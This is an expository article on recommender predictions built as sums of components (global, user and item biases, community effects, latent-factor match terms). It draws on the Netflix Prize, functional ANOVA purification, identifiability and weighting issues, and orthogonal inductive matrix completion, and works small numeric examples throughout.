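# Recommender predictions as sums of separately learned components: how they are built and what they explain

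## What does it mean to predict a rating as a sum of parts?

A recommender system estimates how much a person will like things they have not yet tried, and uses the estimates to choose what to show them. Many recommenders use only past ratings, stored in a table with one row for each user and one column for each item (a film, a song, a product). Each filled cell holds a user's rating of an item. Most cells are empty because a typical user rates only a small part of the catalogue. Matrix completion is the task of filling in the empty cells from the observed ones. Collaborative filtering is the broader name for predicting one person's taste from the behaviour of many people.

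Some recommender systems compute each prediction as a sum of named components. One component is the average of all ratings, another reflects how generously the user rates, a third reflects how good the item is, and the last accounts for what remains, the particular match between user and item. Part of the appeal, separate from accuracy, is that the components look like reasons for the prediction. How far they really are reasons is harder to say and depends on how engineers arrive at them.

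### The ratings table and the test

The best-known table of this kind came from Netflix, then an online DVD rental company. In October 2006 it published a large set of ratings and offered a million dollars to the first team whose predictions beat those of its own system, Cinematch, by 10 per cent. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes the data, which contain 100,480,507 ratings of one to five stars, given by 480,189 users to 17,770 films. That leaves 98.8 per cent of about 8.5 billion cells empty. The ratings are also very unevenly distributed. The average user rated 209 films, but five users rated more than 10,000 each and many rated fewer than five. Almost half of all users rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least-rated film had three ratings. An average rating is therefore precise for a popular film but very unreliable for a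 user who has rated only a few films.

To test how well a model predicts ratings, its builders fit it on one set of ratings, the training set, and score it on ratings not used in the fitting. Netflix withheld about 2.8 million recent ratings. Half of them, the quiz set, produced the scores on a public leaderboard, and the other half, the test set, decided the prize. Teams could test their own models on a further 1.4 million known ratings, the probe set. The score was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Squaring gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars average one star, but their RMSE is 1.22.

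### Why the biases came first

The simplest prediction is the same number for every user and film. Feuerverger and colleagues report that predicting the training average, 3.6 stars, gives an RMSE of 1.1296 on the probe set. Predicting each user's own average lowers the RMSE to 1.0688, and predicting each film's average lowers it to 1.0528. Adding separate user and film corrections to the overall average lowers it to 0.9841. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates the arithmetic with a critical user, Joe, and the film *Titanic*. If the average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, then the estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The 3.7 is the global bias, the 0.5 an item bias and the −0.3 a user bias. "Bias" here means a consistent deviation from the average, not unfairness.

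The 3.9 does not depend on Joe's taste in films. Contestants still put a lot of work into the biases, and many fitted them before anything else. In *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering*, Bell and Koren (2007) estimated the item biases first, then the user biases, and then eight smaller effects, such as the drift of a user's ratings over time. They fitted each effect to the residuals, which are the actual ratings minus everything estimated so far. The eight smaller effects together reduced the probe error from 0.9841 to 0.9657.

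Their main reason was to make ratings comparable. Their method predicted a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of similar films. On raw ratings, it would go wrong whenever a weak film resembled several popular ones, because the popular films' high averages would push the prediction too high. Koren and Bell make the related point, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, that removing the biases isolates the part of the data that concerns the interaction of user and item, so a model of preferences can work on that part alone.

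The stepwise method also takes little computation. For each film, Koren and Bell add up the deviations of its ratings from the global bias and divide by the number of ratings plus 25. For each user, they do the same with what remains of the user's ratings after subtracting the global bias and the item biases, adding 10 instead of 25. The added constants pull estimates based on few ratings towards zero. A film with three ratings, all one star above average, gets an item bias of 3/28, or about 0.11, while a film with 5,000 such ratings gets 0.995. This is a simple case of regularisation, which penalises large parameters to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

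When effects are fitted in sequence, the results depend on the order. When Feuerverger and colleagues removed user effects first and film effects second, the error on the training ratings was 0.9218. The reverse order gave 0.9177, and fitting both together gave 0.9161. The differences in error are small, but each procedure assigns different biases to the same people and films, which suggests that the data alone may not determine how to divide a rating.

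### Latent factors and the match

The match term is the part of a rating that the biases don't account for. A model that learned a separate number for every pair of user and film would fit the training ratings perfectly, but it couldn't predict missing ones, because a pair with no rating provides no data for setting its number. The model therefore has to use the ratings of some pairs to estimate the match term for others.

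The method that became dominant during the contest gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called latent factors. It multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's number in the same position, then adds the products to get the match term. The values are fitted to reproduce the ratings as closely as possible, and nobody specifies in advance what they stand for. Koren and colleagues plotted films by their first two factors from the Netflix data and found patterns that a film-goer would recognise. One axis had lowbrow comedy and horror at one end and serious drama with strong female leads at the other. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* appeared next to each other on the plot, but a third factor separated them.

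Brandyn Webb, the contestant who popularised the approach, went by the name Simon Funk. In Piatetsky-Shapiro's *Interview with Simon Funk* (2007), he suggests looking at the method backwards. Multiplying one column of numbers by one row of numbers produces a whole table, as tall as the column and as wide as the row. The task is to find the column and row whose table is closest to the real one. A table built from a single column and row has rank one, and a sum of 50 such tables has rank 50 at most. "Low rank" means that a few of these tables are enough. For the Netflix data, 50 column-and-row pairs, or factors, require about 25 million numbers, while the full table has 8.5 billion cells. Classical methods for finding the factors need a complete table, so earlier systems had to fill the blanks with guesses first. Funk's procedure used only the observed ratings.

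Together with the biases this gives the standard model of the Netflix Prize years, biased matrix factorisation:

predicted rating = global bias + user bias + item bias + match term

In the notation of Koren and colleagues the match term is the product q·p of the item's factors q and the user's factors p. The fitting procedure looks for the values that minimise

sum over known ratings of (rating − prediction)² + λ × (user bias² + item bias² + |p|² + |q|²)

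where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common way to do this is stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm goes through the training ratings one by one, computes the error of the current prediction, and moves each parameter involved a small step in the direction that reduces the error and a smaller step towards zero. Koren and Bell obtained a quiz-set RMSE of 0.9140 with 10 factors and 0.9009 with 200.

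In this version, the biases and factors are trained together on the same errors, and the penalty influences which of them captures a given pattern. Paterek (2007), in *Improving regularized singular value decomposition for collaborative filtering*, tried both stepwise and joint training. Factors trained on the residuals of a simple baseline reached an RMSE of 0.9094 on held-out probe ratings, while biases and factors trained together reached 0.9039. Joint training predicted better, but the difference may not be due to joint training alone, because the stepwise baseline was a blend of six simple predictors and not just the two biases.

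Matrix factorisation has remained competitive with newer methods. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) retested it on MovieLens 10M, a public set of film ratings on which newer methods had reported steady gains over it for five years. Other researchers had reported errors of 0.803 and 0.8256 for the plain version. With careful tuning, Rendle and colleagues got 0.7720, and a Bayesian variant reached 0.7633, slightly better than the best published result of any kind, 0.7634. They concede that the newer methods might also improve with similar care. Still, the finding shows that a sum of biases and a match term need not be a crude model that people tolerate for its simplicity.

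### A table small enough to check by hand

Biases and individual match leave out tastes shared by groups of people. Feuerverger and colleagues mention that one could sort users and films into groups and add a term for each pairing of a user group with a film group. This term is a community effect, which a more recent method, orthogonal inductive matrix completion (OMIC), learns along with the other components.

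A small example has four users and four films. Users A and B form community 1, and users C and D form community 2. Films P and Q belong to genre 1, and films R and S belong to genre 2.

| | P (genre 1) | Q (genre 1) | R (genre 2) | S (genre 2) | User's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (community 1) | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B (community 1) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C (community 2) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
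| D (community 2) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Film's average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

A gave P five stars. The sixteen ratings total 48, so the global bias is 3. A's and P's ratings both average 3.5, so A's user bias and P's item bias are each +0.5. The three terms add up to a predicted rating of 4 stars, which leaves a residual of 1.

The part of that residual that A shares with the rest of the community is the average residual over the four cells in which community 1 rates genre 1. For A and P the residual is 1. For A and Q the biases predict 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 3, which matches the actual rating, so the residual is 0. It is also 0 for B and P. For B and Q the biases predict 2 and the rating is 3, so the residual is 1. The average of these four residuals, 0.5, is the community effect, meaning that community 1 rates genre 1 half a star higher than the biases predict. The other 0.5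 of the residual for A and P is the match term for that pair, so the full sum is 5 = 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5.

The same steps split every other cell.

| Rating | Global bias | User bias | Item bias | Community effect | Match term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for P | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 5 |
| A for Q | 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| B for P | 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
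| B for Q | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 3 |
| C for P | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

Three of these ratings are identical, but each has different component values. B is a strict rater and Q is a weak film, but Q suits B's taste, which raises the rating to 3. A is a generous rater who also gave Q a 3, because A in particular did not care for it.

The match terms also show how a low-rank model predicts a missing rating. Suppose A had not rated P, and the biases and community effects were known. Within community 1 and genre 1, three match terms remain: −0.5 for A and Q, −0.5 for B and P, and +0.5 for B and Q. If each match term is the product of one number for the user and one for the film, the two users' rows must be proportional. B's terms for P and Q are equal and opposite, so A's must be too, and the missing term is +0.5. Adding it to the other components gives the prediction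 of 5 again. With real data, the biases are not known beforehand, and hiding a rating changes their estimates. Simple averages work in the original example only because every user rated every film.

### Three claims about the same sum

Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation*, divide the field into two approaches. Some researchers build models whose decision mechanism can be inspected, so the explanation comes from the model itself. Linear regression is a standard example of a model that is interpretable by construction. Others leave the model as a black box and explain its decisions afterward. Post-hoc attribution takes this second approach by assigning shares of a finished model's output to its inputs, for instance with Shapley values. Although an additive recommender looks clearly interpretable by construction, someone who offers its components as an explanation makes three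 claims that need different kinds of support.

Predicting a rating as a sum of parts means, first, that the components add up exactly to the prediction. This is true by arithmetic for the model as written, but it can fail in a working system because engineers often adjust the total afterwards. When Feuerverger and colleagues fitted the two biases without a penalty, about 5.1 million estimates came out below one star and 19.4 million above five. If a system trims those estimates to the permitted range, the components no longer add up to the final prediction. The entry that won the Netflix Prize in 2009 was even further from a sum. In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009), Koren describes decision trees that combined as many as 454 separate predictors. Even when the components add up exactly, the prediction may be wrong.

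Another claim is that the parts are labeled correctly, for example that "A's generosity" measures generosity. A good RMSE cannot establish this, because RMSE measures only the error of the total. In his report, Koren let each film's bias vary with the number of ratings the user had entered that day, and the RMSE of the biases alone fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, better than Cinematch's 0.9514. Koren doubted that the improvement had anything to do with the films' quality. He hypothesized that people who rate in bulk, long after watching, remember some films mainly if they loved them and others mainly if they hated them, so the films' biases reflected who had chosen to rate them. Most of the gain disappeared once he added terms for the match between user and film, as one would expect if the biases had been standing in for taste. User biases raise a similar doubt. Koren and Bell found that they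 jump from one day to the next, and suggest mood or a different member of the household entering the ratings as possible causes.

The most demanding claim is that a reader learns why the model produced its result, and this depends partly on what the reader wanted to know. The five parts above answer the question "Why does the model predict 5 for P?" The question "Why recommend P to A and not R?" is about the 1.5-star difference between the two predictions. The global bias, A's generosity and the films' appeal are the same in both predictions, so they don't contribute to the difference. One star comes from the community effect, which is +0.5 for P and −0.5 for R, and half a star comes from the match term. A user bias, however large, never changes the order of that user's recommendations.

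The match term is the most personal component, but "+0.5 for A and P in particular" shows only that the other terms miss something, not what they miss. The term is computed from latent factors, which, as Zhang and Chen observe, have no intuitive meaning. A therefore can't check the "+0.5" in the way that a user of the older neighbourhood methods can check a prediction. Those methods can show the user the previously rated films on which the prediction is based, and Bell and Koren point out that the user can then discount the prediction if it relies on a film that he or she no longer likes.

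## Why can the same predictions be split into different parts?

The calculation for the four-by-four table gave a single set of components because it took averages in a fixed order, first overall, then by user and film, then by community. Other sets of components give the same predictions. For example, subtracting 0.5 from A's user bias and adding 0.5 to A's match term for every film leaves all of A's predicted ratings unchanged. The user bias falls from +0.5 to 0, and the match terms for P, Q, R and S change from 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0 to 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. But A now looks like an average rater who particularly likes three of the four films, rather than a generous rater who dislikes Q.

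These components are not identifiable, meaning that the data and the model allow more than one value for each. Collecting more ratings would not narrow the choice, because the alternative sets of values predict the same rating in every cell of the ratings table.

In a real recommender the match term is a product of latent factors, which rules out some changes of this kind but not all. One factor for each user and each film is enough to produce the match terms in the table. A's factor can be 1, B's −1, and C's and D's 0, while P's is 0.5, Q's −0.5, and R's and S's 0. If we add 0.5 to every film's factor, A's match terms all rise by 0.5 and B's all fall by 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from A's bias and adding 0.5 to B's then restores every prediction, but A, the generous rater, and B, the strict rater, now both have a user bias of zero.

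The penalty on large parameters narrows the choice. Among all the one-factor models that give these sixteen predictions with the same community effects, the sum of squared biases and factors is smallest when A's bias is 0.4. The value is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because squaring penalises one large parameter more than several small ones, so moving a little of the bias into the factors lowers the total. An engineer who penalised biases more heavily than factors would get an even smaller bias for A. The reasons the penalty favours a particular value therefore have little to do with how generous A is.

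### The same function with contradictory readings

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how much the interpretations can differ, using two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The function AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one of them is. Each function equals a constant, plus a main effect for each input (the part that depends on that input alone), plus an interaction (the part that depends on both). The main effects are the same in both functions, even though AND and OR look like two different kinds of interaction. Each input's main effect is −0.25 when the input is 0 and +0.25 when it is 1. The constant is 0.25 for AND and 0.75 for OR.

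| Inputs | AND: constant and main effects | AND: interaction | AND: total | OR: constant and main effects | OR: interaction | OR: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

The two interactions have the same size but opposite signs, as the formulas in Lengerich and colleagues' paper show, although they call the interactions identical. Someone could also write AND as an interaction alone, with no main effects. A reader of that version would conclude that neither input matters by itself, while a reader of the table would conclude that both do, and equally.

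Another of their examples is closer to the match term because it contains a product. The functions x + y + xy and (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1 are equal for all x and y, but the first has two main effects and an interaction, while the second has only an interaction and a constant. Adding 1 to each variable made the main effects disappear, just as adding 0.5 to every film's factor made A's and B's biases disappear. The scale of the output also matters. The product xy contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x + log y, does not. Whether a model has a match term can therefore depend on whether it adds its components in stars or on a transformed scale.

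### Conditions that leave one split

The usual remedy is to impose extra conditions on the components. The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) does this for a function of any number of inputs:

f(x) = constant + main effects + two-way interactions + three-way interactions + …

Hoeffding introduced the functional ANOVA decomposition in 1948 for statistically independent inputs, and Stone and later Hooker extended it to dependent ones. Hooker's version uses a weighting w that sets how much each combination of inputs counts. Every component must be orthogonal to all functions of fewer of the same inputs, meaning that their product averages to zero under w. Interactions therefore contain nothing that a main effect could have expressed.

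For a recommender whose inputs are the user u and the item i, the split is

prediction(u, i) = g + a(u) + b(i) + m(u, i)

where g is the global bias, a and b are the user and item biases, and m is everything that depends on the pair, so the community effect and the match term together. The orthogonality requirement then amounts to four conditions:

- the weighted sum of a(u) over all users is 0
- the weighted sum of b(i) over all items is 0
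- for every user, the sum of w(u, i) × m(u, i) over all items is 0
- for every item, the sum of w(u, i) × m(u, i) over all users is 0

With equal weights, the original split of the table meets these conditions, but the altered one doesn't because A's new match terms average 0.5. To separate the community effect from the match term, match terms must also average to zero within each block of one community and one genre. OMIC imposes orthogonality constraints of this kind during fitting.

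The conditions favor simple terms by assigning everything a user bias can account for to that bias, and only the remainder to the interaction. This convention is sensible, but it isn't a fact about A that we can learn from the ratings.

### Moving the credit back

Lengerich and colleagues also give an algorithm, called purification or mass-moving, that converts a finished model into this form. It works on any model whose interactions fit in a table, such as a sum of decision trees. For each row of the table, the algorithm subtracts the weighted mean from the row and adds it to the main effect of that row's input. It then does the same for the columns. Adjusting the columns can make the row means nonzero again, so the algorithm alternates between the two until every mean is zero. Finally, it centres the main effects and adds their means to the constant. If there are interactions between three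 or more inputs, it starts with those that involve the most inputs and works down. Each step subtracts a number from one component and adds it to another, so the predictions never change.

On the altered table, A's match row (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) has a mean of 0.5. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from each of the four cells and adds it to A's bias, which goes back from 0 to 0.5. Every row and column now has a mean of zero, so the algorithm stops.

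One pass over rows and columns is enough when each pair's weight is the user's weight times the item's weight, because subtracting the column means then leaves the row means at zero. This includes weights that are equal along the rows or along the columns. Netflix users rated different films, so weights based on the actual ratings don't have this property, and removing user effects before film effects gave a different result from the reverse order. Repeated passes would lead to the joint fit whichever effects were removed first.

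For general weights, the algorithm converges, but slowly when the two inputs nearly determine each other. In a two-by-two table with weights of 0.49 in the two diagonal cells and 0.01 in the other two, each sweep reduces the leftover means by only 4 per cent, so halving them takes 17 sweeps. Lengerich and colleagues' statement that the unmoved amount halves with each iteration therefore can't be true of all weightings. In simulations with random weights, nearly all of the mass moved in the first iteration.

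Lengerich and colleagues trained some models to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and guides bail decisions. In a model made of small decision trees, many main effects initially had the opposite sign to those of an additive model without interactions. After purification, the two models were much more consistent. An auditor who read the main effects before purification could have mistaken a feature that raises the score for one that lowers it. In their model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, an artefact that purification removed.

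Fitting the main effects first reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. GA2M, one of the models, estimates main effects and then fits interactions to what remains. When Lengerich and colleagues trained it to predict deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age but considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement that appeared in many interactions.

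Purification can also change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. Earlier researchers simulated five genetic models to test whether random forests, another method based on decision trees, can detect interactions between genes. Their conclusion was pessimistic. After purification, the four models that contain an interaction all have interactions of the same strength, but their main effects differ and are three times as large in one model as in another. Lengerich and colleagues interpreted the results more favourably, concluding that the forests found interactions more easily between genes that also had strong main effects.

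### Which ratings should count, and how much?

The split depends on the weights w. Suppose people watch genre 1 far more than genre 2, so P and Q get weights of 0.4 each and R and S get 0.1 each, while the four users are still weighted equally. A's weighted average is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 3.8. The global bias is still 3, so A's bias rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but A's predicted rating for P is still 5 stars.

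| Component of A's rating of P | Equal film weights | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global bias | 3 | 3 |
| User bias | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Item bias | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Community effect | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Match term | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The extra 0.3 comes out of the community effect. When most of the weight is on genre 1, a user whose community likes genre 1 gives high ratings on average, and under the conditions a high average counts as generosity. C, whose community prefers genre 2, drops from +0.5 to +0.2, so A is now much more generous than C, although the two are equally generous under equal weights.

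Both answers are valid. With equal weights, A's bias measures how A's predicted ratings compare with other people's across the whole catalogue, while weights based on viewing shift the comparison towards the films people usually watch. The two weightings can differ greatly in practice. On the Netflix data, weights based on the number of ratings would count the most-rated film tens of thousands of times as heavily as the least-rated one.

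Researchers disagree about which weighting should be the default. Lengerich and colleagues hold that the correct weighting is the true distribution of the data, which is rarely known, so they try three substitutes: uniform weights, the observed frequencies, and a mixture of the two. On the COMPAS models, the choice considerably changed the strength of the main effects. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also changed their signs. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, defend the observed frequencies by arguing that the model never had access to any other distribution. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also uses the observed frequencies. *SCAN* (2026), which describes a neural network for additive models, takes the observed frequencies of each input separately and multiplies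 them.

Multiplying the separate frequencies of users and films can give a different result from using the frequencies of actual pairs. Suppose each user in the small example gives a weight of 0.4 to each film in the genre their community prefers and 0.1 to each other film. Every user then has the same total weight, as does every film, so the product of the separate frequencies is the uniform weighting, and the global bias is 3. With the frequencies of actual pairs, the global bias is 3.3, because people mostly rate films that suit them, which moves part of the community effect into the global bias.

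Product weights have a technical advantage because they give every user-film pair some weight. But this includes pairs that hardly ever occur, for which the model has little data behind its predictions. Observed frequencies avoid this problem, but they mix what people choose to rate with how they rate it. Uniform or product weights seem better for telling users whether they are generous raters, because these weights compare users on the same films. Observed frequencies are better for describing the ratings a service will actually collect. A report of a user's bias is incomplete unless it also states which weights were used.

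### When the inputs go together

Even a fixed weighting may leave more than one split. Suppose community 1 had rated only genre 1, and community 2 only genre 2. We could add one star to the biases of A, B, R and S and subtract one star from those of C, D, P and Q. The biases would still sum to zero, and the predictions for all observed ratings would stay the same, but the prediction for A and R, a pair without a rating, would rise by two stars. We can't tell from the data whether the users are generous or the films are good, because no one has rated films from both genres.

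Ferrere and colleagues treat the general case of categorical inputs, such as users and items. They prove that the split is unique if every combination of categories has positive weight. If some combinations have zero weight, the split may not be unique. In their simplest example, two inputs are always equal, so either one can account for the whole effect. They regard this ambiguity as a property of the data that affects any additive decomposition of sparse categorical inputs. Their method handles simple terms first and adds an interaction only if the simpler terms can't already express it. For continuous inputs, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding assumption that the density of the data stays above some positive number everywhere in the range.

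Concurvity is the milder situation in which a function of one input closely resembles a combination of functions of the others. A version of it occurs in click models, since relevant results tend to appear near the top of the page. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue that the zero-mean conditions remove the free constants but not this ambiguity. They simulated an outcome that depended on three inputs, one of which was a noisy copy of the square of a fourth. A neural additive model, which learns one function per input, had a test error of 0.528 with the three correct inputs and 0.539 when the fourth input replaced the noisy copy. The error varied by about 0.01 between repeated training runs, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

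More data may resolve the ambiguity, depending on its cause. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a dependence between inputs in the population from one that exists only in the sample. If one input fully determines another, the ambiguity remains however much data there is. A larger sample may separate inputs that merely coincide on the training examples, but the more flexible the model, the larger the sample must be. In the rating example, a few users who rated both genres would be enough to connect the two groups.

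In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025), Park, Kong and colleagues build the zero-mean condition into the network. Each main effect is a sum of smooth steps, and the network sets the heights on the two sides of each step so that the step's weighted average is zero. Interactions are sums of products of these steps, so they average to zero along each input. Park and colleagues retrained their network and two earlier neural additive models with varying data and starting values. Across nine datasets, with and without interactions, their network's components changed least in 17 of 18 comparisons. This stability is an improvement, but the method weights each input separately, so it can't show which of two correlated inputs accounts for an effect.

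*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) starts from dependent inputs instead. Purification needs the distribution of the inputs, which is hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Bénard's algorithm estimates the split of a tree model directly from a sample. Other researchers penalise correlation between the fitted components. Zhang and colleagues object that if two inputs are identical, the penalty leads the model to arbitrarily use one and drop the other. In another of their simulations, the components became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly.

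The practical damage varies. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reports that additive models fitted by very different procedures, some using smooth curves and one using step functions, produced the same profiles even though nothing forced them to agree. But *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) warns that with strongly correlated inputs, a model may arbitrarily end up with either a two-way or a three-way interaction, and which one it learns can change with the random seed. Retraining a few times is an easy test. Disagreement between the runs is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because the same penalty or order of fitting can produce the same arbitrary result every time.

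### Latent factors have no fixed axes

Different factors can give the same match term. Suppose a user has the factors (1, 0) and a film has (0.5, −1). The match term is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = 0.5, all of it from the first factor. Rotating all users and films by the same angle can change this user to (0.6, −0.8) and this film to (−0.5, −1). The match term is then −0.3 + 0.8, which is still 0.5, but the first factor now lowers it. The predictions for all other pairs also stay the same, as does the length of each user's and film's vector of factors. The standard penalty depends only on those lengths, so it can't determine which axes to use.

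The factors can also be rescaled. Doubling every user's first factor and halving every film's leaves each product unchanged. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that whether training fixes the scale depends on the penalty. If training penalises the user and item factors separately, as biased matrix factorisation does, the scale is fixed and the factors can only be rotated, but if it penalises the size of their products, any rescaling is equally good.

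This matters because engineers often measure how alike two items are by the angle between their factors (cosine similarity). Rotating the factors preserves these angles, but rescaling them unequally doesn't. In an extreme case with as many factors as items, Steck and colleagues show that one permissible scaling makes each item similar only to itself. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and three reasonable scalings of the same model gave very different patterns of similarity. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) argues that the training is at fault and proposes forcing every item's factors to have length one while the model learns. That removes the free scaling except in special cases, such as when all items have coordinates of the same size, but it still allows rotations.

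Naming a single factor therefore requires choosing the axes first. A common convention makes the factors uncorrelated and ranks them by how much of the variation in the match terms they account for. This usually settles the axes, apart from their signs. Koren and colleagues saw a contrast in the Netflix films between lowbrow comedy and serious drama. This may well be a real pattern in people's tastes, but the convention determines whether it lies along one axis or is spread over several.

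A convention also doesn't guarantee that the axes mean anything. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that single dimensions of a factorised ratings table rarely correspond to a clear concept. Some researchers therefore train models to keep separate sources of variation in separate dimensions, an approach called disentanglement. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) finds that more disentangled recommenders also have more interpretable dimensions.

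Another option is to constrain the factors so that their values have a meaning from the start. *From latent factors to language* (2025) treats each factor as a type of user, with a predicted rating between 1 and 5 for every item. Each real user is a mixture of these types, with non-negative shares that add up to one. A rotation would generally break these constraints by producing negative shares or ratings outside the scale. A user who is 70 per cent one type and 30 per cent another can look up each type's predicted rating for a film and check the weighted average.

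## How can bias, community and match terms be learned together?

The zero-average conditions determine how to split a full table, but a recommender starts with one that is almost empty. A's bias comes from an average that includes ratings A never gave, and predicting those ratings requires A's bias. Engineers can avoid this circularity by fitting the biases to the known ratings first, then fitting everything else to the residuals. Orthogonal inductive matrix completion (OMIC) instead fits all the components at once, enforcing the zero-average conditions throughout. *Orthogonal inductive matrix completion* (Ledent, Alves and Kloft, 2021) is the final published version of the method, which first appeared in April 2020 as a preprint with the same title.

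### Patterns that cannot overlap

Inductive matrix completion predicts ratings using side information, meaning known characteristics such as a user's age group or a film's genre. *Flexible Matrix Estimation with Side Information* (Agarwal, Choi and Yuan, 2026) gives its standard form as X L Zᵀ. X has a row of features for each user, Z has a row of features for each item, and the learned table L records how strongly each user feature goes with each item feature. The raised T means that Z's rows and columns are swapped so that the tables can be multiplied. The model can predict ratings for a new user who has rated nothing, but it cannot represent tastes that the features miss. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that it can fail when the features are weak or irrelevant.

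In 2015 Chiang and colleagues proposed adding a second low-rank table, R, that uses no features, so that the prediction becomes X L Zᵀ + R. R can capture individual tastes, but it also brings back the ambiguity, because any part of X L Zᵀ can be moved into R without changing a prediction. Only the penalties on L and R determine how the prediction is divided between the two terms.

OMIC rules this out by building the components from patterns that cannot stand in for one another. Its prediction for the whole table is

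prediction = sum over k and l of X(k) M(k,l) Y(l)ᵀ

Each auxiliary matrix X(k) has one row per user, and each of its columns is a pattern over the users, such as "plus for community 1, minus for community 2". The columns of the matrices Y(l) are patterns over the items. The engineer chooses all these patterns before training and makes them orthonormal. This means that the squared entries of each pattern sum to one, and that the entry-by-entry products of any two user patterns, or any two item patterns, sum to zero, even if the two come from different matrices. Training learns only the tables M(k,l), which contain the strengths with which each user pattern combines with each item pattern. Each pair (k,l) is called a block and produces one component of the prediction.

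The fit minimises

½ × sum over known ratings of (rating − prediction)² + sum over k and l of λ(k,l) × ‖M(k,l)‖*

The last factor is the nuclear norm, the sum of a table's singular values. Any table is a sum of column-times-row tables in which the columns are orthogonal to each other and so are the rows, and each singular value is the strength of one of these tables. Penalizing the sum of the singular values pushes the smaller ones to exactly zero, which keeps the rank low.

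The nuclear-norm penalty is closely related to the penalty in biased matrix factorisation, because the nuclear norm of a matrix equals half the smallest sum of squared user and item factors that can produce that matrix. The factors no longer appear in the objective, so the fit does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. OMIC gives each block its own penalty weight λ(k,l), so an engineer can penalise the biases very lightly and the match term more heavily, since the match term has far more parameters and can more easily fit chance patterns.

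### Four blocks, then nine

The variant for biases, BOMIC, uses two user matrices. With m users, X(1) is a single column in which every entry is 1/√m, and X(2) contains m − 1 further columns, each of which sums to zero. The item matrices are built the same way. Block (1,1) is then the same for every user and item, so it is the global bias. Block (2,1) varies across users but not items, so it is the user bias. Block (1,2) is the item bias, and block (2,2) is the match term.

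OMIC+ replaces the constant column with communities. If every user belongs to exactly one community, X(1) has one column per community, with equal non-zero entries for members and zeros for everyone else. X(2) then contains the patterns that sum to zero within every community. This gives a component for pairs of communities, but it does not separate the biases. For example, a user's generosity relative to the community is in the same block as that user's preferences among genres.

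BOMIC+ separates the bias, community and match terms using three matrices for users and three for items. In each set, the first matrix holds the constant, the second holds the differences between communities, and the third holds the differences between members of the same community. Pairing each user matrix with each item matrix gives nine blocks. The number in each cell is that block's contribution to A's rating of 5 for P in the four-by-four table.

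| | All items alike | Item's community | Individual item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users alike | (1,1) global bias: 3 | (1,2) general appeal of the genre: 0 | (1,3) item bias relative to the genre: +0.5 |
| User's community | (2,1) general generosity of the community: 0 | (2,2) community effect: +0.5 | (2,3) community's taste for this item beyond its genre: 0 |
| Individual user | (3,1) user bias relative to the community: +0.5 | (3,2) user's own taste for the genre: 0 | (3,3) match term: +0.5 |

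Four blocks are zero because the example lacks the effects they represent. For instance, both communities are equally generous and both genres are equally popular. In any table, blocks (2,1) and (3,1) make up BOMIC's user bias, and the four lower-right blocks make up its match term.

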